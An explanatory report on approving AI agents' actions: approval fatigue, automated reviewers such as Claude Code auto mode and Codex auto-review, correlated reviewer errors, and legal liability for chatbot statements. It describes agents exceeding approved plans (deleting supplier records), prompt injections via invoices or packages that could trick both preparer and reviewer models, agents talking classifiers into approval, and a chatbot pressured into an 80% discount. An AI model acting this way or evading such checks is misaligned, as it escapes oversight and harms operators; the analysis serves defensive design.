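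Many of those overrides may have been correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts. The physicians were mostly right to override the alerts, which makes the exceptions dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* mentions a study that linked overrides to 22 serious drug injuries in three months.

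*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separately tests two plausible explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. The distinction matters for AI agents too, because more time should help an overloaded approver, but a desensitised one would probably keep approving requests without checking them.

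Catch rates are therefore more informative than approval rates. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 approval prompts, and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. The table applies several measured catch rates to those ten commands, including one from an earlier test of the classifier on 52 real actions that Anthropic's staff had not wanted.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Stopped | Let through |
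|---|---|---|---|
| People, whole experiment | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| People, after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier, same experiment | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier, real unwanted actions | 83% | 8.3 | 1.7 |

At eight seconds each, roughly the average in Yan's study, the 10,000 prompts would also take a person 22 hours.

The classifier's advantage could disappear if the company responds by running more agents. If the classifier lets through 1.1 dangerous commands per 10,000, it would let through as many in total as the human reviewers once the agents produced about 79,000 commands. That volume is plausible, since Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

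### Fewer and larger decisions

Researchers who reviewed the medical evidence recommend raising the threshold for alerts so that physicians see fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same case for AI agents, treating attention as a limited resource. An approver who gets five requests may read them all, while one who gets 300 may approve the harmful request along with the rest. In that case, the system that asks more often produces the worse outcome, even though it is more cautious. This result comes from modelling rather than from observing people.

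Attackers can also exploit long streams of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. It lists alternatives to approving every step, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging actions that can't be reversed.

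Yan's study gives some reason to doubt that showing approvers fewer prompts is enough to make them check properly. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the request. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but still approved the excessive actions 46% of the time. Another group wrote rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that exceeded the request. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

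An agent may also depart from a plan after someone approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. If a manager approves a plan to "tidy the supplier records" and the agent deletes half of them, she never approved the deletion. Approving a plan works better if the system holds the agent to it, for example by granting only the permissions the plan needs.

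For larger decisions, approvers do have time to guard against anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one sees before forming a view. The hospital manager could write down which supplier she expects to choose, and why, before opening the agent's recommendation. This is practical for three contracts a week, though not for 300 shell commands a day.

### Planted tests

A company could also use Anthropic's method as a routine check, occasionally showing its approvers a fake dangerous request and recording who refuses it. Without such tests, the company may not learn how carefully its approvers check requests until after an accident.

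Even a few planted test requests would distinguish good approvers from bad ones. Someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more out of ten. Tests may also keep approvers more alert by giving them more requests worth refusing. If one prompt in 100 is a test, an approver sees about 11 such requests in every 1,000 instead of one.

The tests have to resemble real dangers, or approvers will learn to spot only the tests. They also measure only whether approvers notice problems. A manager who catches every planted order but never refuses a real one, because the ward needs its supplies, will get a perfect score even though her approval is worthless. To address other causes of poor checking, Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures such as rotating approvers before they tire and having them keep doing some of the work by hand.

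### Handing approval to another AI system

Companies have mostly responded to approval fatigue by automating approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Read-only actions and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else and errs towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model examines it again with step-by-step reasoning. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. The second check also raised the share of unwanted actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

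The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. This addresses a weakness described in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the superior depends on what the subordinate chooses to tell her. Human approvers, by contrast, usually read the agent's own account of what it is doing.

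In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those seven cases, so only three requests reached a person. The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it saw, a higher rate than Claude Code's human users, which again shows that the approval rate is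 a poor measure of how carefully requests are checked.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted in a blog post of 8 August 2026 that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He imagined a software package with instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package as part of an ordinary test, and couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. He would prefer to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

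Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with all permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves evidently provided most of the protection, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier. It provides more about OpenAI's reviewer, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. That result supports both automated review and Willison's case for limiting what an agent can reach.

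Automated approval also changes who decides what counts as dangerous. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules on what to block. Users can edit them, but someone who accepts the defaults in effect lets the company that makes the agent set the standard for approving the agent's actions. Users keep formal authority because they can switch back to manual approval at any time.

Human review is shrinking at later stages too. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. This target is sensible for common faults, which soon show up in those figures, but not for rare disasters, because a team could cut its reviews too far and go years without an incident that revealed the mistake.

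Some users still approve the most consequential actions themselves. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each step when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. How carefully they do this will depend partly on how many such changes they have to review in a day.

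## Separation of duties when approvers share an AI assistant

Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive action so that no single party can complete it alone. Companies often do this by requiring a second approver. This makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It also catches mistakes, unless the approvers all make the same ones, which they are more likely to do if they rely on the same AI assistant.

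### Ways to split an action

Under the two-person rule, two people must agree before an action goes ahead. A hospital might require two pharmacists to sign before a controlled drug leaves the safe, and either can refuse.

Another common split is between a preparer, who drafts something, and a checker, who approves it. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, bars people from approving versions they wrote, even if they may approve other people's. The server enforces this rule, so a user can't avoid it by altering the app. *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, lets a company divide work so that the agent that builds a program can't run it and the agent that runs it can't change it.

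In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *k* of *n* keyholders can authorise an action. A hospital could give keys to five directors and require any three of the keys for transfers above $1 million. It could still make these transfers if two directors were on holiday, and a thief would need three keys.

Some of these schemes split a single secret key among the holders. For a 2-of-3 split, software picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. If the secret is 7, the line might be *y* = 7 + 3*x*. One director receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but a director with only one point can't, because a line through that point could cross the axis at any value. Larger values of *k* use curves that take more points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders so that fewer than *k* points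 reveal nothing about the secret.

Adding agents separates duties only if an action then needs more than one of them. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest group that can bring about each outcome in a system. If a hospital gives a second agent the right to pay suppliers, either agent can pay alone, which Chen and colleagues call replication. In the two modes of OpenAI's Codex that use a reviewer, 279 of 597 achievable outcomes needed two parties. In its full-access mode, the coding agent could bring about all of them alone.

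This method treats human and AI reviewers as equivalent. It shows how many parties must take part, but not whether one would notice what another missed.

### The effect of correlated misses

All these arrangements catch mistakes best when approvers fail independently. Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests. If their misses are independent, requiring approval from two approvers lets through 1% of bad requests. A 2-of-3 scheme lets through 2.8%, because any two of the three approvers are enough to approve a request, and a 3-of-5 scheme lets through about 0.9%. If the approvers always miss the same requests, every one of these schemes lets through 10%.

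Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and a short derivation shows where. Let *X* be 1 when one approver misses a bad request and 0 when she catches it, and let *Y* do the same for her colleague. Both miss when *XY* = 1, so the probability of a joint miss is the average of *XY*. That average equals the product of the separate averages, *p* × *p*, plus the covariance of *X* and *Y*. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, each of which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The covariance is therefore *ρp*(1 − *p*), and

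probability that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one approver's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Correlation between approvers' errors raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the approvers are more accurate. If two approvers each miss 1% of bad requests, a correlation of 0.2 raises the share that both miss from 0.01% to 0.21%, about 21 times as high.

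Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the version for two approvers with different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The joint miss rate can never exceed the lower of the two individual rates.

### One summary for every approver

The simplest way for AI to make approvers' errors correlated is for one assistant to brief them all. In a hypothetical hospital, two managers approve supplier payments after reading the same AI summary. In 6.25% of bad requests, the summary leaves out the fact that would reveal the problem, such as a bank account that changed last week, and both managers miss it. Each manager independently misses the problem in 4% of the remaining bad requests.

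Each manager then misses 10% overall, and both miss 6.4%, so the correlation between their misses is 0.6. A third manager with the same summary would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 6.26%, and adding more managers could never bring it below 6.25%.

An assistant can also sway approvers by recommending an answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists shifted their assessments towards an AI system's suggestions, and that time pressure strengthened the effect. If two pathologists see the same wrong suggestion, it pushes both towards the same error.

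People influenced each other's checks long before AI. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on medication safety, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. One nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose had not changed for three shifts.

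One reviewer's influence on another isn't always harmful. In UK breast screening, where two people read each mammogram, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that readers agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first. It found no adverse effect on the service's results, perhaps because the experienced readers were usually right.

There is still little evidence from outside experiments that AI assistants make people's errors more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined forecasts on 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After accounting for forecasters' general movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant shift towards AI models' answers. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus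 forecasters are unusually skilled.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) describes a randomised trial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which allowing reviewers limited use of language models barely changed scores or decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but average scores can stay the same even if reviewers more often miss the same flaws as each other.

### One model as preparer and checker

A company might have one copy of an AI model write a program and another copy review it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the two copies share so many blind spots that together they miss nearly as many errors as one copy alone.

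Models seem able to recognise many flaws in their own code that they didn't avoid while writing it. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. They identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. However, every piece was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, and the request told the models what to look for.

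*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that self-review had opposite results for Claude and Codex. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that Claude checks more of its work while writing, which leaves less to find in a second review.

Sharing a model is probably most dangerous when someone is trying to deceive it. If a hidden instruction in an invoice tricks the agent preparing a payment, it may well trick another copy of the model reviewing that payment. In a 3-of-5 scheme where all five keyholders are agents running the same model, an attacker could get the three approvals needed with one such invoice.

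### Errors that different models share

Giving approvers models from different companies may not make their checks fully independent, because those models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time, compared with about 33% at random.

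Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a correlation of 0.6, so it can't go into the joint-miss formula. An approver can fail on a bad request only by approving it, so the relevant figure is how often both models are wrong about the same request.

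Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure, CAPA, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

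It also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. The link weakened but remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a Llama model, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

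*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, if two judges each have a miss rate of 8%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

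Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people on questions on which people often disagree, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

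Most of this research concerns majority votes, which are a poor guide to separation of duties. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Under a two-person rule, one objection stops a request, so a single approver who is right can prevent a mistake that a vote would let through. But this also causes more false alarms. Kohli's nine models were unanimously correct on only 29% of questions, so a company that gave each of nine such models a veto would hold up many good requests.

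### A person and a classifier

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands makes it possible to calculate a joint miss rate for a person and an AI reviewer. Anthropic published how many of the 1,053 commands the testers refused, how many its classifier blocked, and how many only one of them stopped. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
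| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100 commands, or 9.5%, which is the product of their individual miss rates (86.4% × 11.0%). The correlation between their misses is only about 0.09.

The testers and the classifier probably failed for different reasons. Many testers seem to have approved whatever appeared. Someone who does that misses every command that should be blocked, so their misses can't correlate with anything. The classifier's misses depended on the command and its context.

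The low correlation is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, though. The testers missed so much that the joint miss rate could only have ranged from 9.5%, if the misses were independent, to 11.0%, if the testers had approved everything the classifier missed. Gorbett and colleagues suggest dividing the correlation by the highest value that the two miss rates allow, which gives about 0.62 for this pair. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were evidently hard for both.

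Adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. If the testers had been completely independent of the classifier, they would still have caught only about 16 of the 116, because they refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they had also been as careful as the participants in Yan's study, who blocked about 60% of excessive actions, the testers and the classifier together would have missed about 47.

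The combination may perform worse than these figures suggest, because the testers and the classifier judged the commands separately. A person who knows that software has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

### Making approvers more independent

Switching to a different model family helps less than its popularity suggests. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

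Pairing a strong model with a weaker one may work better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. If a leading model misses 8% of bad requests and a small one misses 34%, roughly their error rates in that study, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But if the small model errs as often on good requests, it will reject about a third of them.

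Buyers can't always tell whether they have two different models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public records of AI-written code rarely reveal which model a product uses. Giving copies of one model different instructions is not a reliable substitute for using different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that doing so didn't help on competition mathematics.

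Better reviewers would also help, because independent reviewers are of little use if they miss most problems. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude models on 55 code changes that had passed a standard set of tests but failed stricter ones. Raising the effort setting reduced the share that Opus 5.5 accepted from 67% to 45%, and no other model or setting did better. The true rate of accepting faulty changes may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

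Giving approvers separate sources of evidence addresses the problem more directly. In the earlier example, one hospital manager could keep using the AI summary while her colleague read the contract and phoned the supplier on a number already on file. If their misses became independent, the joint miss rate would fall from 6.4% to 1%. Even if the colleague missed 20% of bad requests because reading originals is tiring, the joint rate would be only 2%. Medication guidelines use the same idea. The second nurse is supposed to check the dose against the original order before she sees her colleague's result. For code, the equivalent is a specification that was not written by the model that wrote the program.

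Approvers are unlikely to be fully independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways.

Having one approver work without AI has much the same benefit, provided she reads the original documents. If a colleague's assistant wrote the only file she can read, she depends on that assistant too. Reading originals is slow, so this suits a few large decisions better than hundreds of small ones.

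A cheaper option is for the approver to record her judgement before she sees the AI system's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a version in which a person and an AI system decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They recombined more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Decisions made this way were right 4.45 percentage points more often than those of people who received AI advice before their final decision. The second person had to settle between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

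The procedure did better on average because the AI systems were right in 77% of cases. When the AI system was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. In those cases the second person sided against the AI system only 47% of the time, whereas people who had reached their own answer first and then saw conflicting, incorrect advice rejected it 80% of the time. A company that uses approvals to catch rare but disastrous AI errors should therefore keep the blind judgements but change what happens after a disagreement. It could hold the request until someone has investigated the objection, instead of letting a second person outvote the objector.

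A company can measure how independent its two approvers are by separately sending each the same planted bad requests. When each approver misses ten of 100 such requests, the company should expect both to miss the same request about once if their errors are independent, and about six times if the correlation between their errors is 0.6.

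## When an AI agent's commitments bind the person or company behind it

A supplier that receives an order from a hospital's purchasing agent can't tell how many managers should have approved it. If none did, either the hospital has to honour the order or the supplier bears the loss. The law has long had rules for this when the representative is human, and courts are now reaching broadly similar results for software.

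### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the standard summary of the US rules, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in 2006. The Restatement isn't legislation, but courts often follow it. Someone who acts for a principal under these rules is a legal agent.

A legal agent's actual authority depends on what the principal communicated to the agent and what the agent reasonably understood by it. It includes both express and implied authority. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a manager who hands her assistant a document at 3 p.m. and tells him to get it to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He has express authority to send it because she told him to, but she didn't say how. He picks a courier that charges $150, although others would have charged $100 or $75.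 He probably has implied authority to do that, since a reasonable person with the same urgent instruction could think she would want it.

If someone tells her assistant to spend no more than $100 on a courier, he has no authority to book one for $150. In a similar example, Riedl and Desai (2025) say in *AI Agents and the Law* that the assistant would have to pay the extra $50 himself.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal communicated to the outsider. Suppose a hospital makes someone its head of purchasing and for six years pays for everything she orders from a glove supplier. In May it privately tells her to order no more than $10,000 at a time, and in June she places a single order for $30,000 of gloves. She had no actual authority for that order. But the supplier reasonably believed she did because of the hospital's conduct, so the hospital owes the $30,000. It may be able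 to recover its loss from her.

A legal agent can't create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. If a stranger phones a supplier and says he is buying gloves for a hospital, the hospital owes nothing, however convincing he is. It may still become liable if it ratifies the unauthorised deal, which means knowingly accepting it afterwards, for example by keeping the gloves.

Desai and Riedl explain why the law protects the supplier. If principals could disown any deal their representatives weren't supposed to make, they would keep the profitable ones and cancel the rest, so nobody could safely deal with a representative.

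### Why software is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Software isn't a person and can't consent. An official comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions unexpectedly.

A human agent who doesn't disclose whom she is acting for becomes a party to the contract herself, so a supplier can claim against her. Suppliers lose this protection when they deal with an AI agent, because it has nothing they could claim. If a supplier can't find out who is behind the AI agent, there may be nobody to sue, which is one reason Riedl and Desai want AI agents to disclose their principals.

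Treating software as an instrument can also bind a company more tightly than agency law would. A hospital can argue that a human buyer lacked authority, but if its AI agent is an instrument, the agent's order is the hospital's own, much as if the hospital had sent it by fax. Private limits in the agent's prompt then don't affect whether the hospital is bound. The hospital would have to argue instead that no reasonable supplier would have taken the message for a real order, or that the order was a mistake.

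### The electronic-agent rules

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form, takes the same approach. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't a legal agent, and the Act's official comments describe it as a tool.

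The Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. It also allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract, for instance when the individual clicks a button knowing it will complete a purchase. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Under the Act, its user couldn't get out of the purchase just by pointing out that no person had agreed to the price.

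Under the Act, ordinary contract law still decides whether a particular message was an offer and what its terms were. The Act covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically. Its drafters mainly had in mind programs that follow preset rules, although their comments anticipate that courts might have to adapt the Act's definition to more autonomous ones.

The Act also has a rule on errors, but it protects individuals, not companies. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a company's system may be able to cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the error. She must report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. If her AI agent typed the 100, the rule probably would not help her, because it covers errors that an individual makes. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also asks whether a consumer has received proper notice of terms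 that only her AI agent has seen, a question no court has settled.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a chatbot's statements concerns Air Canada's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about these fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the application.

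In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

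The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and is harmed as a result. Rivers didn't decide whether the chatbot had authority or had made a contract. But he set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, so the airline paid as much as if it had kept the chatbot's promise.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its rulings do not bind other courts. The airline also weakened its own case by relying on contract terms that it never produced. A few days after the decision, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an academic mailing list.

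### Dr Rick and Dr Nick

A more senior court reached a similar view of chatbots in May 2026, in a case about advertising. The German company Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 its chatbot told a questioner that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither was, and the website had never claimed they were. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist.

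Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a company under unfair competition law over false answers given by its chatbot, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point. The judgment, which the association has published, treats the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate website text. The judges replied that the company had put the chatbot into operation and had enough control over it. After the association complained, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

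The judges also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. They cited no research for the first claim, though the second is hard to rebut. They did not decide whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

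The company must stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and it must pay the association €260 in costs. The order doesn't require the company to honour the claims, and no court could have made the two men specialists. The ruling therefore strongly supports treating a chatbot's words as its operator's, but it doesn't decide when those words form a contract.

The court in Hamm usually hears appeals, but under German law this type of consumer case starts there, so this was a first-instance judgment. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final as of June, and the higher court does not appear to have ruled since. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, but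 the judgment is against their company.

### The promise that did not bind

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 a man named Liang used a general AI chatbot to look up universities for a sibling, and it gave the wrong location for a main campus. When he objected, it insisted that the answer was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong, and advised him to sue in that court. He sued there, but for only 9,999 yuan.

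According to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, the court dismissed the user's claim because an AI system has no legal capacity and so can't express an intention that the law recognises. The court also held that the chatbot's output was not a binding offer from the developer. It found the developer not at fault because its terms and disclaimers had warned users that answers might be inaccurate. The judgment was at first instance, and neither side appealed.

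The facts explain the different result better than the court's reasoning about capacity. Air Canada's chatbot described Air Canada's own fares to an Air Canada customer, as it was set up to do. The chatbot Liang used was a general source of information, and nothing suggests that its developer had ever offered to pay for errors, so Liang had little reason to think the company was making him an offer. If an AI system's lack of capacity were enough to defeat a claim, a shop could disown every sale its software completed. The usual answer is that the intention to sell belongs to the company that set up the software.

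### Later disputes and California's AB 316

Later disputes haven't settled when a chatbot's promise binds its operator. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, October 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Aachen issued an interim injunction against Google over false claims that its AI search mode made about a senior doctor. Like the Hamm case, this case concerned false statements, not commitments. *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the phone company GoMo in Switzerland refunded 44 francs after weeks of argument over a bill that its chatbot had caused. That dispute apparently ended without a court ruling.

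As of June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper knew of no comparable US decision. A federal court in California has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. However, the alleged agent in that case is the company, not its software.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law would have barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. As DLA Piper explains, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault. The law doesn't create a new right to compensation or make a chatbot's promise a contract.

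### A chatbot that gave 80% off

In early 2026, a customer reportedly spent about an hour persuading a small British business's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes these facts from the owner's Reddit post, so they are one side's account.

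The chatbot had no actual authority to give discounts. Its apparent authority depends on what the shop had shown the customer. The shop had presented the chatbot on its site as its customer service, and shops often give out discount codes through customer service, so a customer offered 10% off could reasonably have believed the offer. But few shops let their staff take 80% off a large order, and nothing from this shop suggested that prices were negotiable.

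The way the customer got the discount made relying on it even less reasonable. After pushing the figure up for an hour, the customer had every reason to suspect that it came from the chatbot yielding to pressure and not from a decision by the shop. The rejected code was a further warning. The case is also close to one the judges in Hamm left open, in which a user provokes the wrong answer.

The law of mistake supports the same conclusion. In English law, a contract fails if one side is mistaken about its terms and the other side knows, or must have realised, this. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers who meant to price hare skins by the piece priced them by the pound, which cut the price to about a third. The court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have noticed the error. An 80% discount is an even larger cut. US law also lets a party out of some mistaken contracts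 if the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

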